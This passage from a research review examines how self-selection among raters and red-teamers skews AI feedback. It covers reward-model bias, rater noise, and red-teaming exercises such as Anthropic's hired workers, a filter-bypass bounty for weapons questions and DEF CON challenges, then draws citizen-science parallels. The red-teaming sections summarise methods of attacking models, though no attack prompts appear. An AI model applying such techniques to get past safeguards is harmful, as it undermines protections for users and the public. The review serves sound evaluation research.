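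Some of the preferences found in these audits come from the language model that developers turned into the reward model, rather than from the raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) scored every word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary as a possible answer, then examined which kinds of words scored highest and lowest. Reward models built on Meta's Llama differed systematically in their values from those built on Google's Gemma. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same source and amount of preference data.

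Inherited values could help explain why PLURAL's five models differed so little, since all five started as the same version of Llama. They also mean that a developer could recruit a perfectly representative panel and still end up with a reward model that leans towards the values of its starting model, especially on subjects where the panel gave few judgments. But inheritance can't explain the differences that Liu and colleagues or Ali and colleagues found, because each study compared models with the same starting point.

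### Raters who disagree with themselves

Some apparent differences in values may be noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people often answer questions on which they have no real opinion. One PRISM participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

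The researchers measured each PluriHarms rater's inconsistency by comparing how much their ratings varied within one type of harm, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters rated harm 13.2 points higher on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half. Removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

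That is a large change, and it may not reflect any difference in values. If one recruitment method attracts more careless people than another, the resulting model could be more permissive even though both groups have the same values. But the measure of inconsistency is debatable, because prompts about self-harm include both requests for help and requests for methods, which a thoughtful rater should score very differently. A rater who judges each prompt on its details will look less consistent by this measure than one who reacts only to the subject, so part of the 18.6% may come from removing careful raters.

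Noise also can't account for all the differences between people. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, gender, politics and other traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so carelessness is a poor explanation for gaps between large demographic groups. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, past ratings helped the organiser, provided that the program matched each record to the right person and the right content. They would not have helped if people's judgments were mostly random.

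Random mistakes narrow the difference between a reward model's scores for two answers, but they change the ranking only if more than half of the judgments are reversed. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer 1, but a fifth of all judgments are accidentally reversed. The recorded share is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and the score difference falls from 1.39 to 0.75. Selection can change the ranking by pushing the share past 50%, as it did in the example with groups A and B. The effect of Ghafouri and colleagues' inconsistent raters falls between the two, because their errors lean in one direction.

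Even random mistakes are easy to overlook. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed some labels in a preference dataset and trained reward models on the result. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between better and worse answers in a small model, while halving the gap in a larger model took about 33%. At 10%, the small model's accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, so a developer watching accuracy would probably not have noticed the mistakes. Mistakes on close comparisons did far more damage than the same number on easy ones.

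Wu also asked 50 people to choose between pairs of answers, then secretly swapped in the answer they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This suggests that asking raters to explain their choices is a weak check on whether they meant them. Their first choices may not have been arbitrary, though, since people can forget which of two unfamiliar texts they preferred a moment ago.

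### From the advertisement to the model

None of these experiments covers the whole process from advertising a task to training a reward model. Ali and colleagues aimed for a balanced sample, which hides any difference in how readily each group accepts the task. Sana and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, reused judgments from people who had signed up years earlier, and Agarwal and colleagues started from a survey unrelated to AI. The studies of titles and slogans measured who signed up but didn't train any models.

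A full test would randomly vary the advertisement, let people choose their items, train a reward model on each group's judgments and have all the models score the same answers. It would also need several rounds of recruitment for each advertisement. In the largest DICES design, models trained on different neutral assignments disagreed on 13% of decisions, so a single pair of models could easily differ that much by chance.

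## Red-teaming: hired workers, vetted applicants and public events

Red-teaming means trying to make a model behave badly in order to find its faults. Developers' own staff do some of it. Developers also hire workers from online platforms, invite selected people to test a particular system, and support public events that almost anyone can enter.

Self-selection does a different kind of damage here than in preference comparisons, where it skews an average. A red team is searching, and a fault comes to light if just one person finds it. If person i has a chance pᵢ of finding a particular fault, and people work independently, then

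P(somebody finds it) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose 300 people take part, 297 testing in English and 3 in Tamil. Each English tester has a 1% chance of finding a certain fault in English, and each Tamil tester has a 5% chance of finding one that appears only in Tamil. There is a 95% chance that somebody finds the English fault and a 14% chance that somebody finds the Tamil one. If the organiser gives 27 of the English testers' places to Tamil speakers, the chances become 93% and 79%. Adding another 300 English testers would not raise the chance of finding the Tamil fault.

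### Fifty prolific workers

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), an early study of hired red-teamers, Anthropic recruited 324 workers in the United States, 307 through Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork. The workers chose their own subjects and tried to get an AI assistant to say harmful things in conversation. Those on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations and could do more than one set.

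About 50 people made about 80% of the 38,961 attacks. That is roughly 620 attacks each, while the other 270 or so averaged fewer than 30. A standard way to express this kind of imbalance is the effective number of contributors:

effective number = (total attacks)² / sum of (each person's attacks)²

If everyone had done the same amount, the answer would be 324. With this split it is at most about 77, and any unevenness within the two groups would lower it further. Paying by the piece probably made the imbalance worse. Ganguli and colleagues noticed that some workers reused one sentence many times with a few words changed, which earns money quickly but adds little to the search.

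Nobody knows much about the 50 most prolific workers. Only 115 of the 324 workers filled in a demographic survey, and because the researchers collected the data anonymously, they couldn't link any worker's background to that worker's attacks. Two thirds of those who answered had a degree, compared with a third of the American population. One was Hispanic, and none was under 25. The survey may have missed all of the 50, who produced most of the data.

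Ganguli and colleagues repeated their analysis with adjustments for the prolific workers and for those who were unusually good or bad at the task. Their main results, which compare models, hardly changed. One of these results is that models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew larger, while other types showed no such trend. The researchers had also assigned workers to models at random, so a few unusual people are unlikely to have created the differences between models.

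However, the adjustment can't show what other people would have found, or correct a bias in how harm was measured. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, but Anthropic did not define "harmful". The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then used its scores both to make models safer and to measure how harmful each conversation was. The choices came from 17,739 attacks on one model. The 50 most prolific workers must have made more than half of these attacks, even if all the other workers' attacks were on that model. If those 50 had an unusual idea of harm, the reward model learned it, and its scores would reflect it whoever made the attack. The workers' own ratings of their success don't depend on the reward model, and they did not show the trend with model size.

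Workers' judgments of harm varied. Three other workers reviewed a sample of 1,000 attacks and rated whether each had succeeded. Agreement among them and the original worker was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The reviewers also labelled the kinds of harm. Discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying were the most common. Child abuse, self-harm, trafficking and terrorism were less common. The instructions encouraged workers to stay within their own tolerance for risk, which protects them but may also mean that the most distressing subjects get the fewest attempts. Nobody tried to obtain harmful computer code, although the models' training data included code. Anthropic's own staff also found successful kinds of attack that the hired workers had missed. Some workers asked about explosives or drugs, but the researchers didn't know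 whether these workers had the expertise to tell a dangerous answer from a wrong one.

### Assigning the targets

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) at Google tried to close such gaps by taking most of the choice away from red-teamers. They recruited 225 people, with a roughly even spread of genders and ethnic groups. A program wrote the instructions for each conversation, randomly selecting the safety rule to attack, the level of aggression, the kind of use and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target. The red-teamer still chose the exact topic. Pay depended on time, so red-teamers earned nothing extra by rushing.

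For attacks on a particular group, half were to come from members of that group and half from other people. Weidinger and colleagues expected members to know the stereotypes about themselves better than outsiders. They also matched the people who judged the results to the group under attack, and report that this made the judgments more sensitive.

The method requires people to write abuse aimed at themselves, or to read it closely. The researchers gave them breaks and let them opt out. These measures are humane, but the people who opt out may be those the stereotypes hurt most, whom the researchers meant to include through matching.

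### Invited testers with a single target

By 2025 Anthropic had a narrower question, which was whether filters could stop a model from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Hired workers were not the best people to answer it, so Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, to a programme on HackerOne, a site where companies pay people to report security faults. The programme offered up to $15,000 for success.

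Every participant was asked to find one method that would get answers to the same ten forbidden questions. They therefore could not drift towards favourite subjects, and the main differences between them were skill and persistence. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400, or about 12 hours per person invited. Nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail an unfiltered model would give, or more than six at close to full detail.

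The strength of this evidence depends on how many people seriously tried. If all 405 did, and each had the same chance p of breaking the filters, the chance that all of them would fail is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁵, which falls to 5% when p is 0.74%. The result is therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.7%, or about seven in every thousand similar people. If only 100 of those invited seriously tried, the limit rises to about 3%.

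This test is concerned with people who want to build a weapon, but Anthropic could hardly invite them, since anyone who succeeded would end up holding dangerous information. Inviting experienced red-teamers makes the test harder than one with ordinary users. But the result doesn't show how often real attackers would fail, because they may have more time, more specialist knowledge and no wish to tell the company what they found.

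### Two summers at a hacker conference

A public event can admit people without an invitation, but only those who can travel to it. In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, could test language models from eight developers at an event organised by AI Village, which runs part of the conference, and two non-profits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. About 2,500 people queued before the doors opened, and 2,244 took part over two and a half days, according to *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' summary of their data.

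SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states, around a tenth of the participants. This is the clearest effect of location at any of these events, because the organisers evidently thought the students would not have come otherwise. The summary doesn't give the ages or occupations of the other 2,000 or so. They had to want to attend a hacker conference and be able to get there.

Participants chose from 21 challenges and held 17,469 conversations, an average of about 830 per challenge. The most popular challenge, getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, drew 2,350 conversations. Making a model do bad arithmetic came second with 1,668, and a network security challenge came third with 1,378. Among the least popular were challenges on false information about citizens' rights, with 275 conversations, and on models that overcorrect when asked about minorities, with 191.

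Hackers may prefer challenges involving secrets and numbers to those involving civil rights, but the challenges also differed in other ways. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that false claims about a political figure or event earned 20 points and bias against a group earned 50. The bias challenge drew 773 conversations, only slightly more than the 741 for political misinformation, so points alone didn't determine which challenges people chose. People also know when they have found a credit card number, whereas they need to check a false claim about citizens' rights and compare two answers to identify overcorrection. A few persistent people can also produce many of the conversations on a hard challenge.

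The work was spread much more evenly than in Anthropic's study. The three winners together made 58 of the accepted submissions, about 2%. Few people can have made hundreds of attempts, because others were queuing outside.

OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the main conclusions of the organisers' report. Successful attempts often looked like ordinary conversation, so people with no bad intentions could lead a model to tell them what they wanted to hear. When users were aggressive, models mostly matched their tone and did not escalate.

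The conference hosted a second event a year later, with a different task. Participants had to compare the behaviour of a single open model, OLMo, with its documentation and write reports of flaws. *To Err is AI* (2024) counts 495 participants and 200 reports. Attendance was down by 78% at the same conference, so the venue evidently doesn't determine attendance. Other things changed besides the task. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the 2023 event as a high-profile partnership with the White House and its successor as "less flashy and more procedural".

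### What each group looked for

Weidinger and colleagues compared their own conversations with samples from Anthropic's hired workers and from the first DEF CON event. They also included conversations that real chatbot users had flagged because the model behaved badly. Software grouped all the conversations by meaning into 20 themes, and the researchers named each theme. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

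| Theme | Anthropic's workers | DEF CON 2023 | STAR | Flagged by real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Gender and race bias | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |
| Medicine and wellness | 3.7% | 3.8% | 14.2% | 3.9% |
| Personal and financial data | 3.2% | 12.7% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Mathematics | 0.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
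| Software and image analysis | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 13.5% |

The groups hardly overlap, and the tasks explain much of this. Mathematics makes up 9.2% of the DEF CON sample, and the arithmetic challenge made up 9.5% of all conversations at the event. STAR's red-teamers concentrated on bias because the program assigned them that topic. Only Anthropic's workers could choose their topics almost freely, though they had seen a short list of examples.

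The last column is more worrying, because advice and software account for 44% of the conversations that real users flagged but no more than 1.3% in any of the three red-teaming projects. Users flag useless answers as well as harmful ones, though, and those who flag anything are self-selected, like people who press thumbs-down. Some of the models under attack may also have been unable to analyse images. Still, bad advice can do real damage, and none of the three ways of recruiting led many people to look for it.

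### From an online contest to a room in Virginia

People can take part in an online event without travelling. In September and October 2024, Humane Intelligence ran an online contest for a pilot project of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency for measurement standards. Anyone aged 18 or over who lived in the United States could enter, and 457 people enrolled, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). The organisers particularly invited AI researchers, security specialists, lawyers and policymakers, so the entrants were not necessarily a cross-section of the public.

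The tasks in NIST's pilot were deliberately mild. Participants tried to make one application reveal the plots of television series, another suggest food that broke a user's dietary rules, and a third give false travel information. The spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information (NIST, 2025). Such stand-ins spare people distressing material, but they may attract different participants than a task like extracting medical records would.

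NIST also asked ordinary users to try the applications for their intended purposes, allowing a rare comparison with red-teamers. In its three published examples, risk scores based on annotators' labels were 3.52, 3.75 and 3.74 out of 10 for red-teamers' sessions, and 3.06, 3.58 and 3.56 for ordinary users' sessions with the same applications. The scores differed by less than half a point in each example, even though both the people and their instructions were different. Three examples are limited evidence, but they suggest that an ordinary user can run into many of the same faults without looking for them.

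An in-person event followed on 24–26 October, alongside a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Kennedy and colleagues say the organisers chose its red-teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the online contest. The red-teamers worked in two teams on office software and other tools that four companies had submitted. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that around 40 people attended and found 139 new ways to make the systems fail. A participant confirms in *unofficial publication* (2025), a short note on a Williams College site, that the full report never came out.

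None of this can show the effect of taking part in person in Virginia, because the people who went there had scored higher than the rest, attacked different systems and had different instructions. To measure that effect, the organisers could have invited a random 30 of the top 60 scorers to Arlington and given the other 30 the same work at home. They would also have learned how many of those invited couldn't travel.

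### Nine countries in Singapore

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, held an event in November 2024 to look for cultural stereotypes in four models. Partner institutes in nine Asian countries helped choose the 54 invited experts, who worked in fields such as linguistics and sociology and travelled to Singapore. An online round in December had 308 participants from seven countries. The figures come from IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025).

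| | In Singapore | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 | 308 |
| Time available | Half a day | 12 days |
| Replies flagged as biased | 2,209 | 3,104 |
| Flagged per person | 41 | 10 |
| Share that annotators accepted | 60% | 61% |

In-person participants flagged four times as many replies each as online participants did, in far less time. A fixed schedule and teammates nearby may have helped, but people who accept an invitation to fly to Singapore are probably also keener than people who log in from home. Annotators accepted almost the same share of flagged replies from both groups, so there is no sign that the online participants were worse at recognising bias. This is only a rough comparison, because the two rounds also differed in countries and languages.

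The participants' home countries, rather than the venue, influenced which kinds of bias they prioritised. Before the event, the experts voted on which kinds were most important in each country. The Indian group put caste first. The South Korean group included physical appearance, and the Vietnamese group chose age, explaining that prejudice in Vietnam tends to favour the old over the young. No group put disability or sexual orientation in its top three, and neither became a separate category in the challenge. The Chinese group gave religion a low priority and then seldom tested it.

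Each country had six people on average, and a different six might have voted differently. Japan's six came from two universities and three organisations concerned with AI, according to the University of Tokyo (2024).

Annotators accepted 67% of the flagged replies in regional languages and 49% of those in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but acknowledges that people may attack more skilfully in their own language. The gap may also come from differences between annotators. IMDA's staff and associates judged the English replies, while an annotator from each country judged the others, and IMDA found that ideas of what counts as bias varied a good deal. Having the same bilingual people judge both sets would have helped test this explanation.

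One of the 21 challenges in Las Vegas asked red-teamers to test other languages, but it drew 414 conversations, or 2.4% of the total. In Singapore the organisers made regional languages half of the exercise and invited people who spoke them. If the Singapore event had been held in Las Vegas with the same guests and rules, it would probably have found much the same faults.

The agency held another challenge in 2026, on whether applications leak confidential data. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 people from 14 countries took part and found that applications tended to leak sooner in languages their makers had not tuned them for. The two challenges covered quite different subjects, but both found a weakness outside English, so it is harder to attribute the first result entirely to the annotators.

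### The wording of the instructions

The people in Singapore were told to behave like ordinary users, while Anthropic's workers were told to make the AI "behave badly". Comparing the two events can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the people. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* by using an AI model as the attacker, so the attacker stayed the same when the instructions changed.

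The experiment began with five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human red-teamers, including Anthropic's from 2022. A model wrote nine versions of each set, each naming one of three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm or loss of autonomy) at one of three levels of detail. The attacker followed each of the 45 versions in 100 attempts on each of five models, and another AI system judged the 20,812 usable results.

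Instructions with examples led to harmful answers 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined harm were associated with a lower rate, 15.1% compared with 18.7% for those that didn't. Short and long instructions drew harmful answers more often than medium ones. The kind of harm named in the instructions typically changed the odds of getting a harmful answer by a factor of 1.24, and the choice of model under attack changed them by a factor of 1.31. Increases of that size would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21% respectively. If an organiser reports that a model rarely causes physical harm, the result may therefore reflect the instructions as well as the model.

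The results for the kind of harm and the level of detail are firmer than those for examples and definitions, because the researchers deliberately varied the kind of harm and the level of detail. The original five sets differed in their examples and definitions but also in other ways, and with only five sets it is hard to know which difference mattered. The pattern held when the researchers repeated the work with a more capable attacker.

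It is unclear whether people would respond in the same way. They may ignore the instructions, get bored or use an idea from the news. If the task description appears in the advertisement, its wording can affect both who signs up and what they do. An organiser could separate these effects by recruiting under two different advertisements and then giving each recruit one of two sets of instructions at random.

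Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 228 published red-teaming exercises and methods, and in 190 of them AI systems carried out the attacks. Automation removes the problem of who volunteers, but whoever writes the attacker's instructions then makes much of the choice about what to look for. In Anthropic's 2022 study, 324 people could disagree about what was worth trying.

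## Citizen science: how subject and place change the volunteers

In citizen science, members of the public do unpaid scientific work, such as counting birds or testing river water. Thousands of projects cover many subjects, and volunteers can join or leave as they like. A small share of projects publish figures on who takes part, which lets researchers compare volunteers across subjects on a larger scale than is yet possible for AI feedback.

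### Subject, format and who volunteers

Waugh, Lindsey and colleagues (2023), in *Demographics of Public Participation in Science*, made the largest such comparison. They collected published figures on 157 projects with 151,854 participants. For 121 of these projects, they then modelled the share of volunteers who were women, White, retired or holders of a graduate or professional degree:

ln(share / (1 − share)) = baseline + subject + format + year + region

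Each project's subject was biodiversity, health or physical science, and its format was online or hands-on. The researchers gave projects with more participants more weight, up to 100 participants. For each trait, they dropped subject, format or year from the model if it made no significant difference. The table lists every effect that remained.

| Trait of volunteers | Projects | Feature | Coefficient (95% interval) | Odds multiplied by |
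|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 115 | Each later year of publication | +0.26 (0.17 to 0.34) | 1.30 |
| Women | 115 | Online, compared with hands-on | +0.62 (0.36 to 0.89) | 1.86 |
| White | 14 | Health, compared with biodiversity | −1.24 (−2.09 to −0.56) | 0.29 |
| Graduate or professional degree | 33 | Online, compared with hands-on | +0.56 (0.32 to 0.80) | 1.75 |
| Retired | 53 | Health, compared with biodiversity | −1.48 (−1.76 to −1.21) | 0.23 |
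| Retired | 53 | Physical science, compared with biodiversity | −0.97 (−2.00 to −0.12) | 0.38 |

The logistic function turns these coefficients into percentages. In the model for race, the baseline for biodiversity projects is 2.96, so the predicted White share of volunteers is 1 / (1 + e^−2.96), or about 95%. For health projects, the total is 2.96 − 1.24 = 1.72, which gives about 85%.

Those figures come from only 14 projects, at most four of them on health. If the baseline is right, the interval for the health effect puts the White share of volunteers in health projects between 70% and 92%. Simple averages over a few more projects show a gap in the same direction, with 92% for biodiversity and 73.5% for health, but its size is uncertain. The retirement model uses more projects and predicts that 32% of volunteers in biodiversity projects are retired, compared with 15% in physical science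 and 10% in health. However, the researchers had to estimate most of the retirement figures from volunteers' ages.

The results for online projects are less convincing because they disappear or reverse in the simple averages. Women made up 45.0% of volunteers in online projects and 45.5% in hands-on ones. People with graduate degrees made up 31.7% of volunteers in online projects and 35.8% in hands-on ones, though only five online projects reported education. The National Academies' *Learning Through Citizen Science* (2018) also reports the opposite pattern for gender on SciStarter, a website that lists projects, where women were 68% of the users who joined hands-on projects and 57% of those who joined online ones.

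The trend looks too steep. If 40% of volunteers were women in 2016, a coefficient of 0.26 a year would raise the share to 71% by 2021. Waugh and colleagues think that the rise is real but that their model probably overestimates it.

They also compared volunteers in 21 projects in the United States and Canada with census figures for the areas where the projects recruited, although few projects reported every trait. Volunteers were more likely than local residents to be White in all six projects with figures on race, and more likely to have a graduate degree in four out of five. Women were over-represented in 10 out of 17. Volunteers were older in nine out of ten projects, by about 17 years on average, but the census figures include children and many of the projects surveyed only adults.

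Even a strong correlation across projects would not show that the subject attracted different people, because nobody assigned subjects at random, as August and colleagues did with slogans. Health projects often begin in a particular community, such as Flint, Michigan, during its water crisis. Their volunteers may be more diverse because of where the organisers recruited, and the same people might have joined a bird project if asked. The model adjusts for region, but its regions are parts of continents, too large to capture differences between neighbourhoods. Projects that publish demographic figures may also be unusual, since only about 7.5% of the papers Waugh and colleagues reviewed included them.

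Figures on volunteers alone can't give a participation rate, because they leave out people who didn't volunteer. For *The Diversity of Participants in Environmental Citizen Science* (Pateman, Dyke and West, 2021), interviewers visited a cross-section of households in Great Britain and asked 8,220 people whether they had ever helped to collect environmental data for science. Overall, 7.5% had. The rate was 8.1% among White people, 3.9% among Black people and 3.4% among Asian people. It was about 16% in the two highest social grades, which cover managers and professionals, and 3.3% in the lowest.

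These traits interacted. Participation rose with social grade among White people but not among people from ethnic minorities. Among people from ethnic minorities, 2.6% of women and 5.7% of men took part, compared with 7.4% of White women. Weighting volunteers by ethnicity, gender and social grade one at a time could therefore leave some groups badly under-represented. The survey didn't compare subjects, so it can't show whether these gaps are wider in projects on birds than in projects on, say, air pollution.

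### The same people in several projects

Waugh and colleagues counted each person once per project, but they couldn't tell whether someone had joined several projects. *Citizen Science as an Ecosystem of Engagement* (Allf, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) combined 3,894 survey responses with records of 3,649 people who had clicked "join" on SciStarter, and found that 77% overall had joined more than one project.

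The share of respondents who had joined other citizen science projects varied greatly. Nearly 90% of those from the Christmas Bird Count, an annual count that began more than a century ago, had joined other projects, mostly also about birds. Only 25% of those from Candid Critters, which lends people cameras to photograph wild mammals in North Carolina, had done so. Its organisers had deliberately recruited hunters and library users, who may have had less previous contact with citizen science.

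The surveys probably overstate the overlap, because people who join many projects are presumably more likely to fill in a questionnaire. An estimated 12% of Christmas Bird Count volunteers responded, compared with 47% for Candid Critters. On SciStarter, survey respondents had joined 3.9 projects on average, while the click records, which don't depend on survey responses, gave an average of 2.9. Even the lower figure implies a good deal of overlap, although some people who clicked "join" may not have taken part.

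Many projects can therefore draw on a fairly small group. In all three surveys, 88% to 96% of respondents were White, compared with 60% of Americans, and 43% to 53% had a graduate or professional degree, compared with 12% of Americans. If the same birdwatchers volunteer for five bird projects, finding that the volunteers in all five are mostly White is closer to one piece of evidence than to five. The same could happen with AI feedback. PRISM, HUMAINE and Ali and colleagues' study all recruited through Prolific, so their results may agree partly because they shared raters.

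### Gaps on the map

Volunteers who work outdoors choose where to go as well as which project to join, and many stay close to home. *The Geography of Participation* (Perkins, 2025) cites a national survey in which 95% of American birdwatchers watch near home and 44% travel to do it. Records tend to be scarce where few volunteers live.

Perkins measured these gaps in two of the largest projects. On eBird, birdwatchers submit lists of the birds they have seen, and on iNaturalist, people share sightings of any living thing. Perkins matched 66 million eBird records and 1.7 million iNaturalist records from 2018 to 73,056 census tracts, areas with roughly 4,000 to 6,000 residents each. Perkins first estimated the chance that a tract had any records, then the number of records in tracts that had some.

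Perkins reports that an urban tract with no White residents had a 28% chance of having any eBird record, compared with 83% for an entirely White tract. The published coefficients give somewhat higher chances, 45% and 93% at a median household income of $60,000, but the gap is around 50 points either way. Volunteers submitted more than 11,000 eBird records from a group of five Baltimore tracts where 72% of residents were White and the median income was $107,000, with records from every tract. They submitted about 400 from another five, where 4% of residents were White and the median income was $44,000, and three of those tracts had none.

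eBird and iNaturalist had different gaps in the same cities. At equal incomes, the odds of having any eBird record were 94% lower in an urban tract with no White residents than in an entirely White one. For iNaturalist the odds were only 28% lower, and income was a stronger predictor than racial composition. One possible reason is that eBird users have to identify the birds themselves, whereas iNaturalist users can post a photograph for others to identify. This comparison is more informative than one between projects in different places because both covered the same neighbourhoods in the same year.

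Perkins considers two explanations for the gaps. One is that poorer neighbourhoods may have fewer parks and less wildlife, and so attract fewer visitors, although birdwatchers will visit sewage works and landfills if the birds are good. The other is that the projects fail to reach people who live in these areas. Lack of interest is an unlikely cause, because about 34% of Americans who watch wildlife near home are not White, compared with 5.2% of eBird users.

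The pattern isn't universal. In rural areas, a tract's racial make-up made no significant difference to whether it had any eBird records, although income did. *Evaluating the use of semi-structured crowdsourced data to quantify inequitable access*, another analysis of eBird, also found that income and the share of White residents predicted the number of lists submitted. However, it describes a study in Buffalo, New York, that found no such link. Only 50 of Buffalo's 287 tracts had any lists, so that study could easily have missed a link.

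Similar gaps occur in projects unrelated to wildlife. Mahmoudi and colleagues (2022) found in *Mapping for Whom?* that Whiter and richer tracts were more likely to have a volunteer's rain gauge. Rainfall can vary a lot over short distances, so a gauge across town is a poor guide to flooding on a street without one.

In Illinois RiverWatch, volunteers choose which streams to monitor and often return to the same one every year. *The Demographics of Citizen Science Participation and Its Implications for Data Quality* (Blake, Rhanor and Pajic, 2020) compares the locations of 933 monitoring sites with a federal index that combines water pollution with residents' income, race and other traits. Only 13 sites were in the tenth of areas with the highest scores, where an even spread would have put about 93. Volunteers had visited two of those 13 in the previous five years. The comparison is rough,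 since those areas may have fewer streams, but the researchers, who work with the programme, suspect that its data have made the state's rivers look cleaner than they are.

Encouraging volunteers to travel further could fill gaps in a project's map, but it could also give even more influence to people with the time, money and health to make the trips. Bandara, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Socioeconomic Differences and Spatial Recording Behaviour among Contributory Citizen Science Participants*, found that people who range widely tend to submit more records and cover a greater variety of species. Age, income, gender, health and dog ownership helped predict who travelled.

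Volunteers also choose what to record once they get there. WashU's *How bias shows up in maps made with citizen science data* (2024) describes the biologist Elizabeth Carlen's work on these biases. She points out that few people photograph rats or pigeons for iNaturalist. People may also report animals they see in a park but ignore those they pass on the way to work. Chatbot users may be just as selective about which responses they rate with a thumbs up or down.

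### Recruiting through partners

Organisers can try to reach different people by working with schools, churches or other groups that already know them. *Diversifying Large-Scale Participatory Science* (Lin Hunter, Johnson and Cooper, 2023) tested this in Crowd the Tap, a project that helps American households find out whether their water pipes contain lead. Of 3,198 households, 497 joined on their own. Most of the others came through school and university classes, student interns who recruited in their communities, or a volunteering scheme for employees of the phone company Verizon.

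| | Joined on their own | Came through a partner | US population |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 67.4% | 55.4% | 58.9% |
| Black | 5.1% | 11.4% | 13.6% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 5.1% | 11.5% | 19.1% |
| Asian | 4.6% | 7.2% | 6.3% |

Households that came through partners were also less likely to own their homes, which suggests lower incomes. The researchers' tests confirmed the differences for White and Black households but not for Hispanic or Asian ones. The comparison with the country is approximate because the last column counts individuals, while the project counted households and put mixed ones in a separate category.

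The share of volunteers who were White differed by 12 percentage points between two ways of joining the same project. This is slightly more than the 10-point gap between biodiversity and health projects in Waugh and colleagues' model, so differences in recruitment could account for a gap of that size even if the subject had no effect.

This was not a randomised experiment either. The organisers picked some partners for the people those partners could reach, and many students took part because a teacher had set the work. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from requiring people to take part rather than from attracting a wider range of volunteers. That may not matter to an organiser who needs a balanced sample, but reluctant students might take less care over the task.

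The households recruited by any one partner were often less diverse than those that joined on their own. Interns from historically Black universities recruited 27 households through churches (81.5% Black) and 30 through a health organisation (96.7% Black). These 57 households included about one in seven of the project's Black households. High schools supplied about 70% of the Hispanic households, while interns from mostly White universities recruited mainly White ones. The combined group resembled the country's population because the organisers had found partners whose imbalances offset one another.

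An AI developer could recruit raters in the same way. To avoid the confounding found in PRISM, it would need to give every partner's raters prompts drawn at random from the same set.

### Counting birds and collecting preferences

Scientists can check volunteers' bird records against a separate survey, because the birds are there whether or not anyone counts them. If nobody has visited a polluted stream, the organiser can send a trained person from anywhere to test it. But when a group is missing from a preference dataset, people from other groups cannot fill the gap, because the developer wants to measure the missing group's own opinions.

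Suppose a tenth of a state's streams are badly polluted and score 40 out of 100 for quality, while the rest score 70. The true average is 67. Suppose also that only 1.4% of the sites volunteers visit are on polluted streams, matching the share of RiverWatch sites in the highest-scoring areas. The volunteers' average will then be 69.6. The error is small, and a few dozen visits to randomly chosen neglected streams would reveal it. A developer can run a similar check by giving the same comparisons to a random sample of the public, but those people can refuse, so self-selection may also affect the check.

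Even professional records have gaps. *Revealing biases in insect observations*, which compared academic and volunteer data, found that both groups' records were concentrated near cities, with academics' records also concentrated near protected natural areas and volunteers' near roads. The volunteers covered more of the map. Combining the two sources gives a fuller picture because both describe the same insects. But if two groups of raters disagree about an AI system's answer, combining their ratings produces an average that may suit neither group.

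Methods for catching mistakes don't transfer easily to AI feedback either. On eBird, software flags reports of birds that are unlikely for the place and date, and an experienced volunteer follows up with the person who made the report. Like Cai and Li's screening method, a filter that flagged unlikely preferences would also catch people with unusual tastes.

Volunteers' attitudes also matter more in preference data than in counts. *The role of intrinsic motivation in sustaining citizen science participation* (2025), a study of a corporate volunteering scheme, cites research on The Birdhouse Network, whose members were much more likely than other people to hold pro-conservation views. Those views need not distort a count of eggs in a nest box, but they would matter a great deal if the same people were judging a chatbot's answers about hunting.

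Red-teaming is more like a bird count when any skilled tester can confirm the fault, such as a leaked password. Judging whether a stereotype is insulting is closer to expressing a preference, so the organiser still has to ask the people it might insult.

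## Forecasting tournaments: what people reveal by the questions they answer

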